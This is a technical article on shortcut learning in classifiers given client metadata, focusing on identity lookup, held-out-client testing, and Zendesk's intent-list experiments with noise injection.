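# Shortcut learning in classifiers that receive client metadata

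## What client metadata tells a classifier, and how reliance on it is tested

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. Often a single classifier handles data from many sources, and its operators include the source with each input. For example, a company that runs the help desks of several hundred businesses may train one model to sort all incoming messages, called tickets, by topic, and give it each ticket's text and a code for the business that received it. The code can help because "my card isn't working" probably means a payment problem at a bank and a locked door at a gym.

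The code also lets the model classify a ticket without using its text. If nearly all of one shop's tickets are refund requests, a model that recognises the shop can answer "refund request" regardless of the text and usually be right. Its accuracy on that shop is then poor evidence of how well it will work for a new client. These two uses of the code are hard to tell apart because both raise the score on ordinary test data.

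The *client* is the customer, company, annotator, hospital or other source of a group of examples. The *content*, written $x$, is the part of the input to classify, such as the text of a ticket. *Client metadata*, written $m$, is information about the client that the model receives along with the content, so it computes $f(x, m)$ instead of $f(x)$, as an ordinary classifier does. The metadata may be a *client identifier*, which is a code or name that singles out one client and has no other meaning. It may also consist of attributes that can apply to other clients too, such as an annotator's age or a company's industry, or it may be a *label list*, the set of labels that the client uses.

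### What the metadata can legitimately add

The frequency of each label, $p(y \mid c)$, differs between clients, where $y$ is the label and $c$ is the client. Knowing these frequencies helps most when the content is vague. A ticket that reads "please help, this is the third time I've written" could be about many things, so the sensible guess is whatever that client's customers usually want.

Two clients may also file the same, perfectly clear text under different labels, so that $p(y \mid x, c)$ differs between them. (By Bayes' rule, a difference in label frequencies also shifts this quantity when the text is vague.) Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, study cases where the best label for the same content varies from one source to another. One of their examples is sentiment annotation, where each annotator counts as a client. Of five people who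 rated the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life", two found it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative, so a classifier given only the sentence cannot match all five ratings.

Zhu and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much metadata reduces the best achievable error rate in such a setting. Suppose that, given content and metadata, the probability of the most likely label always exceeds that of the second most likely by at least $\gamma$. Suppose also that two independent draws of the metadata for the same content result in different most likely labels with probability at least $\epsilon$. Then the best classifier with metadata has an error rate at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$ below that of the best classifier without it. For example, if $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the error rate is at least six percentage points lower with metadata.

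Under the same theory, client metadata doesn't help the best possible classifier when one function of the content is best for every client. An image experiment in the paper roughly supports this. Telling the classifier whether an image was a photo, painting, cartoon or sketch added 1.4 points with a small version of the image model DINOv2 and 0.2 points with a large one. However, the theorems all concern the best possible classifier, not what a model learns from a finite number of clients.

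The remaining legitimate use of client metadata is to rule out labels that a client doesn't permit. A software firm has no use for "wrong shoe size", so a model can exclude that label. *Intent Detection at Scale* (Narotamo, Aparício and colleagues, 2023) describes a support-ticket system that uses a list of each client's permitted labels. A program can apply such a list even to a new client. If the model receives only a client identifier, it has to memorise from past tickets which labels go with that identifier.

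A fairly long label list comes close to identifying the client, because even twenty labels, each either on the list or off it, allow about a million different lists. A model can treat the list as a set of options or simply as a long identifier.

### Identity lookup

The word "shortcut" in its present sense comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A *shortcut* is a rule that predicts well on data like the training data but fails when an incidental correlation no longer holds. The paper's example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so either shape or location was enough to tell them apart. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern but no better than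 chance once the positions changed, which showed that it had learned location rather than shape.

The shortcut that matters for client metadata is *identity lookup*, in which the model recognises a known client and predicts what was usual for that client in training. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did something similar without an explicit identifier. It recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

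For a known client, looking up memorised label frequencies can substitute for real knowledge of them, because those frequencies are what the task requires. Lookup can also handle client-specific meanings if the model stores which phrases a client files under which label. It fails for new clients, because the model has stored nothing about them. The stored information can also become outdated for existing clients, for example when a shop launches an app and starts receiving many reports of login problems.

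So is lookup an error or not? A recent formal definition makes the answer depend on where the model will run. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the label, beyond what the core part provides, under the training distribution, and carries none under the deployment distribution:

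$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(deployment)}.$$

Shortcut learning is then reliance on the spurious part of the input. A client identifier is spurious if the model will serve new clients, but not if it will serve the same clients and their habits hold, because the identifier then stays informative. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified definition of shortcut learning. For client metadata, a definition that depends on deployment seems right.

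### Two splits and a toy example

Researchers usually test a classifier with a *random split*, which shuffles all examples and sets some aside for testing, so the same clients appear in the training and test sets. A *held-out-client split* sets aside whole clients, so no test client appears in the training set. Medical researchers, whose "clients" are patients, call these record-wise and subject-wise splits.

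Suppose clients A and B send equal numbers of tickets, each either a refund request or a login problem. Refund requests make up 90% of A's tickets and 10% of B's. A rule that uses only the client, labeling every ticket from A "refund" and every ticket from B "login", is right 90% of the time. A second rule uses only the text. If 60% of tickets are clear enough for it to label correctly and the other 40% are so vague that it can only guess at random, its accuracy is 60% plus half of 40%, or 80%, for any client.

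On a random split, the identifier rule scores 90% and the text rule scores 80%. On a new client, C, whose tickets are half refunds and half login problems, the text rule still scores 80%. The identifier rule has no entry for C, so it scores 50% whichever label it falls back on. Someone who compares the rules on a random split will therefore pick the identifier rule, and would have to hold out clients to see that the text rule does better on new ones.

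A better rule than either is to read the text when the ticket is clear and use the identifier when the ticket is vague. For A and B, this rule gets all of the clear 60% right and nine tenths of the vague 40%, for a total of 96%. For C, it has to guess on the vague tickets and scores 80%.

| Rule | Known clients A and B | New client C | A and B, identifiers shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier only | 90% | 50% | 50% |
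| Text only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Text where clear, identifier where vague | 96% | 80% | 80% |

The *metadata gain* is the score of a model trained with client metadata minus the score of the same model trained without it, on the same test set. Here the text rule serves as the model without metadata. The identifier rule has a gain of +10 points on known clients and −30 on the new one. The combined rule has a gain of +16 on known clients and 0 on the new one. A positive gain on known clients is therefore very weak evidence of which kind of rule a model has learned, and the gain on new clients is stronger evidence.

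The gain can be negative even for the combined rule. If 90% of C's tickets were login problems and the model happened to treat C's unfamiliar code like A's, it would get only 10% of the vague tickets right and score 64%, well below the text rule's score.

### Baselines that never see the content

An *identifier-only baseline* is a classifier that receives the client metadata and none of the content. In the toy example, it is the rule that scores 90%. It shows how high a classifier can score without using the content, so a full model that reaches 91% on the same random split has not been shown to interpret the ticket text well. Geirhos and colleagues recommend baselines of this general type, which lack the intended features but may still perform better than expected.

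Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, show how strong an identity-only baseline can be. They classified short segments of EEG from 63 people, 33 of whom had major depression. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.9996 when the training and test sets contained segments from the same people, and 0.939 when they contained different people. They then trained a classifier only to recognise individuals, with no diagnoses in the training data, and afterwards looked up the diagnosis of each person it identified. Its AUC, computed per person, was 1.000.

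Identity was thus enough to produce the near-perfect score, but the original model may also have used other information. The score of 0.939 on people not seen in training suggests that the recordings hold some signal of depression. An identifier-only baseline shows that lookup could explain a result, but further evidence is needed to show that it does.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, test how much a classifier relies on identity by scrambling the labels. They reassign "patient" and "healthy" at random among the people in a dataset, keeping all of each person's recordings under one label, and then train and test on a random split. This removes the disease signal, so the classifier can only learn to recognise people. On voice recordings from 22 participants in a smartphone study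 of Parkinson's disease, classifiers trained on scrambled labels still reached an AUC of about 0.95. The classifier trained on the true labels scored in the middle of the range for scrambled labels, so it was mostly recognising people. On a finger-tapping task with equally few participants, the true labels gave a clearly higher score than the scrambled ones, so the classifier had also learned something about the disease. The method requires each client to have a single label, so it can't be used for most help desks.

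### Noise in the metadata

*Noise injection* is random corruption of the metadata, and it serves two quite different purposes.

One way to measure how much a classifier relies on client metadata is to train it as usual, then give each test example the metadata of another, randomly chosen example and see how much worse the predictions get. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines the *model reliance* on a variable as the expected loss with the variable scrambled divided by the expected loss without scrambling. The scrambling must make the variable uninformative about the label while leaving its overall distribution unchanged. A model reliance of 1 means no reliance, and a model reliance of 2 means the loss doubles.

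In the toy example, shuffling the identifiers raises the identifier rule's error from 10% to 50% and the combined rule's error from 4% to 20%. The ratio, or reliance, is 5 in both cases, even though the identifier rule uses no ticket content and the combined rule is the best available. The drop in accuracy does differ, at 40 points for the identifier rule and 16 for the combined rule. Test-time noise measures how much a model depends on its metadata, but not whether that dependence is good.

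Shuffling can also create combinations that never occur in reality, such as retired children, an example from *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026). The model has to extrapolate to such inputs, so part of the measured loss comes from the inputs being unrealistic. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) had already identified this as a significant source of error in flexible models. Client metadata seems especially prone to this problem. If a ticket about a cracked phone screen is paired with a bank's identifier, the model's output is weak evidence of how it behaves on real tickets. Borgonovo and colleagues propose restricted shuffles that keep the new points close to the real data. For clients, the equivalent would be to swap identifiers only between similar businesses.

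Noise can also be added during training to discourage reliance on the identifier. Suppose the developers of the toy system replace the identifier with a randomly drawn one in a fraction $q$ of the training tickets. Half of the replacements are correct by chance, so the identifier rule now scores $0.9 - 0.4q$ on the training data. Once $q$ exceeds a quarter, this falls below the text rule's 80%. The noise makes the identifier less useful relative to the text, but an ideal learner would still use it on vague tickets, where even a noisy identifier is more accurate than a random guess. How real models respond depends on conditions that only controlled experiments can isolate.

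### What the held-out-client split cannot settle

Holding out clients is not always the right test. A pure identifier cannot help on a client absent from training, since no training example linked that client's code to anything. The combined rule in the table loses its whole 16-point gain on client C, but it is still the right rule for A and B. A gain that disappears on new clients shows that what the model learned from the metadata does not transfer, not that using the identifier was wrong for clients in the training data.

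Testing on new clients is more informative when the metadata consists of attributes or other descriptions, because what a model learns from these could transfer. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to predict the star ratings of product reviews by 1,252 people and tested it on 1,334 others. The metadata for each review was twenty other reviews by the same person, without ratings. Accuracy on the new reviewers was 73.4%, against 72.2% without the metadata. The gain is small, about the size of the variation between runs of the model without metadata, but the model could not have achieved it just by looking up known reviewers. Results with label lists are harder to interpret, because a model may match a new client to the known client with the most similar list and copy that client's habits, which is only sometimes sound generalisation.

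Medical researchers have disagreed about how to split data into training and test sets. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argued that test data should relate to training data in the same way that the data met in actual use will. A diagnostic tool will be used on new patients, so it should be tested on patients who aren't in the training data. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) collects two reviewers' comments and a reply.

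Max Little objected that people differ so much that holding some of them out of training changes the distribution of the data. The model may then do badly because its training set lacks part of the pattern it needs, not because it had relied on identity. He added that splitting the data this way cannot remove a confound, though it can expose one. For example, if all the healthy participants are young, a model can diagnose by age on new people too. Saeb and colleagues replied that, in a small enough group, a random split would make it possible to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

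Gaël Varoquaux's position seems the most useful for client metadata. If the model will be used on new clients, all of a client's data belongs on one side of the split. If it will make predictions about known clients over time, each client should appear on both sides, with the later data held out for testing. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, a review of how test information leaks into training, likewise say that whether a split is sound depends on the task. A help desk needs both tests because it serves both existing and new customers. A random split is not quite right even for existing customers, because it lets the model train on tickets that came later than the ones it is tested on.

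### The participation gap

Research on federated learning makes this distinction precisely. In federated learning, many clients, typically phones, train a shared model together while their data stays with them, and most of the phones that later use the model never took part. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) separates two losses in performance. The *out-of-sample gap* is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the clients that took part. The *participation gap* is the difference between its error on that new data and its error on clients that never took part. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) adds the two to get the full gap between training and the wider population, while *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning*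 (2026) derives separate bounds for the two gaps.

A random split contains no new clients, and a held-out-client split mixes the effect of new clients with the effect of new data, so neither can isolate the participation gap. Yuan and colleagues therefore use a three-way split, holding out some clients entirely and part of the data of every remaining client. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs that they divided into artificial clients, each with similar-looking images, accuracy was 99.8% on the training data, 57.2% on new data from participating clients and 54.2% on data from held-out clients. The participation gap was thus 3.0 points of the total 45.6-point fall. Across their six datasets, the gap ranged from 0.3 to 3.0 points.

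They also found that the participation gap depends on how clients differ. The gap almost vanished when they made artificial clients of handwritten digits that differed only in how often each digit occurred. It appeared when the clients were real writers, each with their own handwriting, even though their digit frequencies varied less. These models received only the content, so they had no identifier to help them exploit a client's label frequencies. When a model does receive an identifier, unequal label frequencies are what make lookup useful, as with clients A and B.

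A model can lose accuracy on new clients even if it never had an identifier to look up, so the drop in accuracy from known to new clients is a poor measure of identity lookup. The change in the metadata gain is a better measure, because the model without metadata is tested on the same new clients.

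## Support tickets: a model given each client's list of intents

Zendesk's clients are businesses that use its help-desk software to answer customers. Narotamo and colleagues, who worked at Zendesk, call a ticket's label an *intent*, such as "delete account" or "refund request". Their 2023 system gives a classifier the ticket's text and the client's list of intents. They also altered the lists after training and, in other runs, added noise to them during training, so the paper is useful for judging how much these two tests can establish.

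### Why one model for everyone

A single classifier for all clients sometimes predicts an intent that makes no sense for the client, such as a product refund for a healthcare provider, and clients then lose confidence in it. Separate models for each industry make fewer such mistakes, but each one needs training and maintenance. This approach also requires assigning each client to one industry, which works badly for a business that operates in two.

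Narotamo and colleagues first checked whether a generic model would be less accurate than industry-specific ones. Their models for software, e-commerce and finance scored 72.4%, 60.5% and 66.4% on tickets from their own industries, and the generic model, still without a label list, scored 72.4%, 60.1% and 66.3%. The similar scores aren't very surprising, because the industry models weren't very specialised. Many intents belong to several industries, so the software model trained on 86% of all the training tickets and the e-commerce model on 84%. The finance model trained on only 58%, but its test tickets came from only four clients.

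A client's list of intents can help even if the model never receives it. Choosing the generic model's highest-ranked intent that was on the list raised accuracy on the full test set from 65.7% to 67.1%. In all their later experiments, though, the researchers used a harsher filter that counts any prediction outside the list as wrong. Some of the gain they report from giving the model the list might therefore be available more simply, by searching the ranking.

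The dataset has 683 intents and tickets in nine languages. The training set holds 359,012 tickets from 646 clients, and the test set holds 50,668 tickets from 394 clients. The split is random and preserves the share of each intent. The test tickets are also a subset of the validation set, which was used to decide when to stop training. This probably inflates all the scores a little without much affecting the comparisons between models.

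### How the list enters the model

The ticket's subject and description go through XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual text encoder, which turns them into a vector of 768 numbers. The label list is a string $m$ of 683 zeros and ones, with a one for each intent that the client uses. A learned matrix $W$ projects it to 16 numbers:

$$z = Wm = \sum_{j:\, m_j = 1} w_j.$$

Each intent $j$ has its own learned vector $w_j$ of 16 numbers, and the model adds up the vectors of the intents on the client's list to get $z$. The network concatenates $z$ with the text vector, reduces the result to 128 numbers, passes it through one more small block of layers and produces a score for each of the 683 intents. The filter then checks whether the top-scoring intent is on the client's list.

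During training, the part of the network that handles the list also has 90% *dropout*, which sets a random nine tenths of its values to zero at each step so that the model can't depend too heavily on any of them. Narotamo and colleagues don't specify whether these values are the list entries or the 16 sums. Dropout is normally off at test time.

Sixteen numbers seem too few to pass on 683 yes-or-no answers in a form that the next layers can use. They probably give the model a rough indication of what sort of business sent the ticket, while the filter rules out intents exactly. However, sixteen real numbers are more than enough to tell 646 clients apart.

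### Lists made from an older model's predictions

Zendesk was still collecting lists from its clients, so the researchers built substitutes from the past predictions of a model already in production. They controlled the length of these lists with a setting called *coverage*. At 100% coverage, a client's list contains every intent the production model had predicted for that client. At 99%, it contains only enough of the most frequent intents to account for at least 99% of the client's tickets. For a client with 10,000 past tickets, this means removing the rarest intents, which together account for about 100 tickets.

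A small reduction in coverage makes the lists much shorter. The median client has 264 intents at 100% coverage, 155 at 99% and 123 at 98%. So more than a hundred of its intents together account for at most 1% of its tickets, and some of them are presumably mistakes by the older model.

The lists may also leak information about the test tickets. Narotamo and colleagues don't say whether the lists include the older model's predictions for those tickets. If they do, a rare intent on a small client's list would be a hint about a particular test ticket, and part of the gain at 100% coverage would come from such hints.

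### Changing the lists after training

Clients add and remove intents, and retraining the model for every new one would be expensive. To simulate these changes, the researchers trained models on lists with one level of coverage and tested them on lists with another. Their baseline is the text-only model with the same filter, so any difference is the metadata gain from using the list as an input.

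| Test coverage | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of list | 264 | 155 | 123 | 104 | 91 |
| Accuracy of text-only model with filter | 65.7% | 64.4% | 63.5% | 62.1% | 60.9% |
| Gain, model trained at 100% coverage | +3.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Gain, model trained at 98% coverage | −1.9 | +2.3 | +2.9 | +2.5 | +2.2 |

The model trained at 100% coverage scores 69.2% when the test lists also have 100% coverage and 59.4% when they have 96%. The text-only model, which never sees a list, loses 4.8 points over the same change, because a shorter list makes the filter reject more correct answers. (This is more than lists covering 96% of tickets should cause, presumably because rare intents are more common among the labelled test tickets than in the traffic from which the lists came.) The filter's effect on the baseline doesn't explain the other 5.0 points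 of the first model's loss, which are the fall in the metadata gain from +3.5 to −1.5. Those points may be evidence that the model had memorised the lists.

The opposite change is easier to interpret. When the model trained at 98% coverage receives lists with 100% coverage, the filter becomes more lenient and the text-only model improves by 2.2 points. But the model with the list drops from 66.4% to 63.8%, so the longer list must be causing errors. Narotamo and colleagues write that such results raise concerns about overfitting.

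Identity lookup would explain the drop. If the model had learned to recognise each client by its exact list of intents, 141 extra entries would make the list harder to recognise, and the model would apply patterns it had learned for a different client, or none.

A simpler explanation is that the model is sensitive to the length of the list. The vector $z$ is a sum over the listed intents, so going from 123 to 264 intents more than doubles the number of terms. In *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied this effect in networks whose inputs contain varying numbers of zeros. In their simplest case, a linear network with entries missing at random, the average output is proportional to the share of entries that aren't missing. They found the same tendency in realistic networks. One that predicts deaths in hospital from medical records gave a patient a higher probability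 of dying when the record included more examinations.

Yi and colleagues propose dividing each input by its number of non-zero entries and multiplying by a constant. On the largest of three film-rating datasets, this cut one recommendation model's error from 0.886 to 0.846 on a five-star scale. Their theorems don't apply directly to label lists, because the gaps in those lists are far from random, but Zendesk's model does use the kind of sum they describe.

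The results fit a length effect fairly well. For the model trained at 100% coverage, the gain falls by 3.2, 4.3, 4.7 and 5.0 points when the median list loses 109, 141, 160 and 173 intents, or about three points per hundred intents in each case. However, any gradual dependence on the entries could produce a similar pattern.

The meaning of an entry also changes with coverage. In training lists with 98% coverage, a one means that the intent is fairly common for the client. In a list with 100% coverage, a one may mean only that an older model predicted the intent once. A model that reads this list as it learned to will therefore overrate more than a hundred rare intents, even if it doesn't recognise the client and the list's length doesn't affect it.

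All three explanations predict a loss when coverage changes, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Two small additions would have helped: retraining with each list divided by its length to see how much of the loss remains, and replacing some of a client's intents with the same number of others, which changes the list's entries but not its length.

### Flipping entries during training

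To make the model more robust, Narotamo and colleagues injected noise into the lists during training. At noise level $k$, each of the 683 entries flips with probability $k$, meaning that an intent on the list drops off or one that wasn't on it appears. Each client's list therefore varies during training, which is essential because a random list drawn once for each client and then kept would identify the client perfectly. They trained all these models at 98% coverage and tested them at every coverage level. The table shows the metadata gain in points over the text-only model with the filter.

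| Entries flipped in training | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.9 | +2.3 | +2.9 | +2.5 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| 5% | +0.6 | +2.2 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| 10% | +0.4 | +1.5 | +1.6 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| 20% | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 50% | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

On average, 5% noise does best, and the researchers recommend it. Its advantage comes entirely from the 100% column, where it turns a loss of 1.9 points into a gain of 0.6. At the other four coverage levels it lowers the gain, by about 0.4 points on average. Whether to add noise therefore depends on how much the lists will change in use. The model without noise is still slightly ahead if a typical client's list grows from 123 to 155 intents, and falls behind only if the list grows to 264.

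An average difference of 0.2 points is also small for this kind of evidence. Each score is sensibly averaged over four training runs. But to test significance, the researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of one test set and ran a paired t-test on the subset scores. The subsets overlap, so they aren't independent samples, and the test can give very low p-values for tiny differences.

The noise also makes the lists longer, because a typical list has far more zeros than ones. For a client with 123 intents, 5% noise removes about 6 and adds about 28 wrong ones, leaving about 145. At 20%, the total is about 210, more than half of them wrong. Noise therefore trains the model on longer lists that contain irrelevant intents, like those it receives at 100% coverage. This could explain the improvement in that column whether or not the model had ever recognised clients.

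### Why the 50% result had to come out as it did

Narotamo and colleagues suggest that the model trained with 50% noise simply learned to ignore the lists and rely on the ticket. That is true in a sense, but the model had no alternative. Let $m$ now stand for a single entry, either 0 or 1, and let $\tilde m$ be its value after the noise. An entry of 1 stays 1 with probability $1-k$, and an entry of 0 becomes 1 with probability $k$, so the mean is

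$$E[\tilde m] = (1-k)m + k(1-m) = k + (1-2k)m.$$

The mean entry for an intent on the list differs from the mean for an intent off it by $1-2k$, where $k$ is the noise level. This difference is the signal left in the entry. It falls from 1 without noise to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 at noise levels of 5%, 10% and 20%, and to zero at 50%. At that level every entry is a coin toss independent of the client, so no learning method could get information from it.

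The 50% run is a check on the method. If the model had still shown a clear gain, information about the client would have been reaching it some other way, such as through a bug in the noise code. The run also shows that 683 useless inputs do little harm, since accuracy stays within 0.3 points of the baseline. It can't show what a model tends to do when the list is informative.

### Does the noise hide the client?

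Noise is supposed to discourage identity lookup, so it matters whether a client is still recognisable from its noisy list. Narotamo and colleagues don't report how similar their clients' lists are, so the calculation below assumes a degree of overlap between clients.

The median client has 123 intents at 98% coverage. Two clients with 123 intents each would be fairly similar if they shared half of them, since two random lists of that length drawn from 683 intents would share only about 22. Each client would have about 61.5 intents that the other lacks, so their lists would differ in 123 positions. With 5% noise, the first client's noisy list would differ from its own true list in about 34 of the 683 positions and from the other client's true list in about 145.

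| Entries flipped | Signal left, $1-2k$ | Distance to own true list | Distance to the other client's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 123 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 34 | 145 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 68 | 167 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 137 | 210 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 342 | 342 |

An ideal matcher that knows both true lists would pick whichever is nearer to the noisy one. Only the 123 positions where the true lists differ affect this choice, and the matcher can be wrong only if the noise flips at least 62 of them. At 20% noise, the expected number of flips is about 25, and the probability of 62 or more is below one in a trillion. Even with 645 other clients to choose from, all overlapping this much, the matcher would be wrong less than once in a billion tries. Noise at this level starts to hide a client's identity only when another client's list is nearly identical. If two lists differed in just ten entries, the matcher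 would confuse them about 2% of the time.

Zendesk's model can't match lists to clients as well as an ideal matcher could, because it receives each list only as 16 weighted sums. If the weights were random, the best possible guess between the two clients would be wrong about 0.02% of the time at 5% noise and about 10% of the time at 20% noise. Training can find better weights, though the heavy dropout makes this harder. No noise is injected into the lists at test time, so it doesn't interfere with any association the model has learned between a list and a client's habits. The recommended 5% noise therefore does almost nothing to conceal who the client is.

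### What the noise can change

One effect of the noise is to break any rule that needs an exact copy of the list, or that hangs on a handful of entries. This is easiest to see in a linear model with squared error. A flipped entry has variance $k(1-k)$ whether it started as a 0 or a 1, so if $v_j$ is the model's weight on entry $j$, the expected loss on an example with target $y$ is

$$E\Big[\big(y - \textstyle\sum_j v_j \tilde m_j\big)^2\Big] = \Big(y - \textstyle\sum_j v_j E[\tilde m_j]\Big)^2 + k(1-k)\textstyle\sum_j v_j^2.$$

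The last term penalizes large weights. Shifting the prediction by 1 through one entry adds a penalty of $k(1-k)$, while the same shift through a hundred entries with equal weights adds only a hundredth of that. Zendesk's network isn't linear and uses a different loss, but its training should also broadly favor rules that pool many entries.

Unfortunately, identity lookup can be such a rule, because a model can recognise a client from the overall pattern of its list, just as it can tell that a client is probably a bank. The noise does the most damage to the most clearly legitimate use of the list, which is checking a single entry to see whether the client permits a particular intent. At 20% noise, an intent that appears on a typical noisy list is really on the client's list only 47% of the time. In principle, the noise could even encourage lookup, since a model that has recognised the client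 can recall its true list from other tickets.

The results give some reason to doubt that this happened. At 98% coverage, the gain shrinks from 2.9 points without noise to 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 as the noise rises to 20%. A model that recognised clients perfectly would have kept nearly all of the gain. So either much of the gain came from something more fragile than recognition, or the model couldn't pool the noisy entries well enough to recognise clients reliably. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the second is quite plausible with only 16 sums and so much dropout.

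Noise also makes the whole list less informative relative to the text, as in the toy example with clients A and B, so relying on the list for any purpose helps a model less. A better result after training with noise is therefore evidence of robustness to changed lists, which is what Zendesk wanted, but very weak evidence about lookup. The researchers' separate test on clients absent from training is more relevant to lookup.

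### How such systems work in 2025 and 2026

Zendesk seems to have kept the basic design. Zendesk (2024) announced a single model containing the intents of all its industries, from which each account gets only the relevant ones. In March 2026, Zendesk still said that the selection depends on the account's ticket conversations. This description fits equally well with a model that takes the list of intents as an input and a text-only model whose output is filtered.

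What has changed is how clients add to their lists. Zendesk (2025) made *custom intents* generally available, along with the option to switch intents off. An administrator writes a name and a description for a new intent, and Zendesk applies it to incoming tickets immediately, with a limit of 50 active custom intents per account. During the trial period, this feature ran on a language model from OpenAI. The company also proposes new intents every week based on an account's tickets and may itself deactivate intents that are no longer relevant. Real lists therefore do change between retrainings, as Narotamo and colleagues assumed, though mostly in smaller steps than the jump from 123 to 264. (Since June 2026, Zendesk (2026) has called intents "topics", without changing how they work.)

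The 2023 model represents each intent as a position in a string of 683 digits and has to learn what each position means from labelled tickets. Adding a 684th intent would require a new position and more training. A language model that receives the intents' names as text can often infer what a new intent means from its name.

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares a fine-tuned classifier with a language model that is given a list of intents. The motivating case is a voice-assistant platform where each client's app has its own intents. To imitate this, the paper splits the 150 intents of CLINC150, a public collection of short requests, into two imaginary apps with 75 intents each. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the first app scored 96.8% there and 0% on the second. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5, with no training on the task and only the relevant app's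 list in its prompt, scored 94.3% on the first app and 93.9% on the second.

The 0% also follows from the set-up, since the classifier has no output for any of the second app's intents. Claude's two scores are more informative. It had no training tickets from either app, so it couldn't look up the app's habits and must have used the list as a set of options, although it may have been trained on CLINC150 itself from the internet. But the imaginary apps differ only in their lists. No sentence has different meanings in the two apps, so the experiment leaves out the cases where knowing a client's habits would help most.

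On ATIS, an older set of questions about flights with plenty of training data, Rodrigues and Vas found that the trained classifier beat Claude by 95.9% to 84.1%. Claude also took about a second per request, against 2.4 milliseconds for the classifier. They recommend a trained classifier when the intents are stable and labelled examples are plentiful, and a language model with a list of intents in its prompt when each client brings new ones.

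*REIC* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon customer-service system that searches a store of labelled queries for those most similar to the new one. A language model fine-tuned on the task then chooses among the intents attached to those queries. The list of options depends on the query instead of the client, and adding labelled examples to the store is enough to introduce a new intent. Trained on data from both of Amazon's lines of business, the system reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.572, compared with 0.516 for a RoBERTa classifier.

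Zhang and colleagues also trained it only on queries about third-party products and tested it on queries about Amazon's own devices and digital goods. Its accuracy there was 0.283, about half the 0.574 recall it achieved when training had included them. Claude models without this training did better, scoring 0.389 with the same retrieved examples and 0.308 with 20 fixed examples. The researchers call their system robust to unseen domains because it beats Claude with fixed examples overall, but that figure includes the third-party queries on which it had trained. The system can output only intents that it retrieves, so the store must have contained queries from the new line of business. The failure to transfer was therefore mainly in what the model had learned in training.

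Others train the language model on prompts whose lists vary. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) compares ways of training models for several customer-support tasks at Dialpad, which sells business phone systems. In one task, the model names the purpose of a call, choosing from 8 to 10 categories drawn from a pool of about 33. Varying the categories in this way could affect whether the model memorises the lists. Training on all the company's tasks together raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on this task from 44.0% to 61.5%, measured on 200 calls. Laskar and colleagues don't report results for categories or shortlists that were missing from training. The shortlists come from a limited number of prompt templates, and if each template belongs to one customer, the list could still identify that customer.

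## Support tickets: the test on clients the model had never seen

The last experiment by Narotamo and colleagues is more relevant to identity lookup than their tests with altered lists. They held out every ticket from "a few clients" for testing (10.6% of the data) and split the other clients' tickets between training (77.7%) and validation (11.7%). They compared three models: one that receives only the ticket text, one that also receives the client's list of intents, and one that receives both but was trained with 5% of the list's entries flipped at random. As before, a filter counts any prediction outside the client's list as wrong.

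The training lists had 98% coverage. Each score is an average over test lists at five coverage levels, from 96% to 100%. The scores for known clients come from the earlier random split.

| Model | Known clients | Gain | New clients | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 63.3% | | 45.0% | |
| Text and list | 64.9% | +1.6 | 45.4% | +0.4 |
| Text and list, 5% noise | 65.1% | +1.8 | 45.9% | +0.9 |

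Narotamo and colleagues conclude that the model uses the lists as information "rather than relying solely on them as client identifiers". The word "solely" makes this a modest claim. A pure identifier can't help with a new client, so if the gains in the last column are real, the model has learned something transferable from the lists.

Not much of the gain transfers to new clients, though, with about a quarter transferring without noise and half with it. The list corrected a net 4.4% of the text-only model's errors on known clients but only 0.7% on new clients, even though there were more errors to correct.

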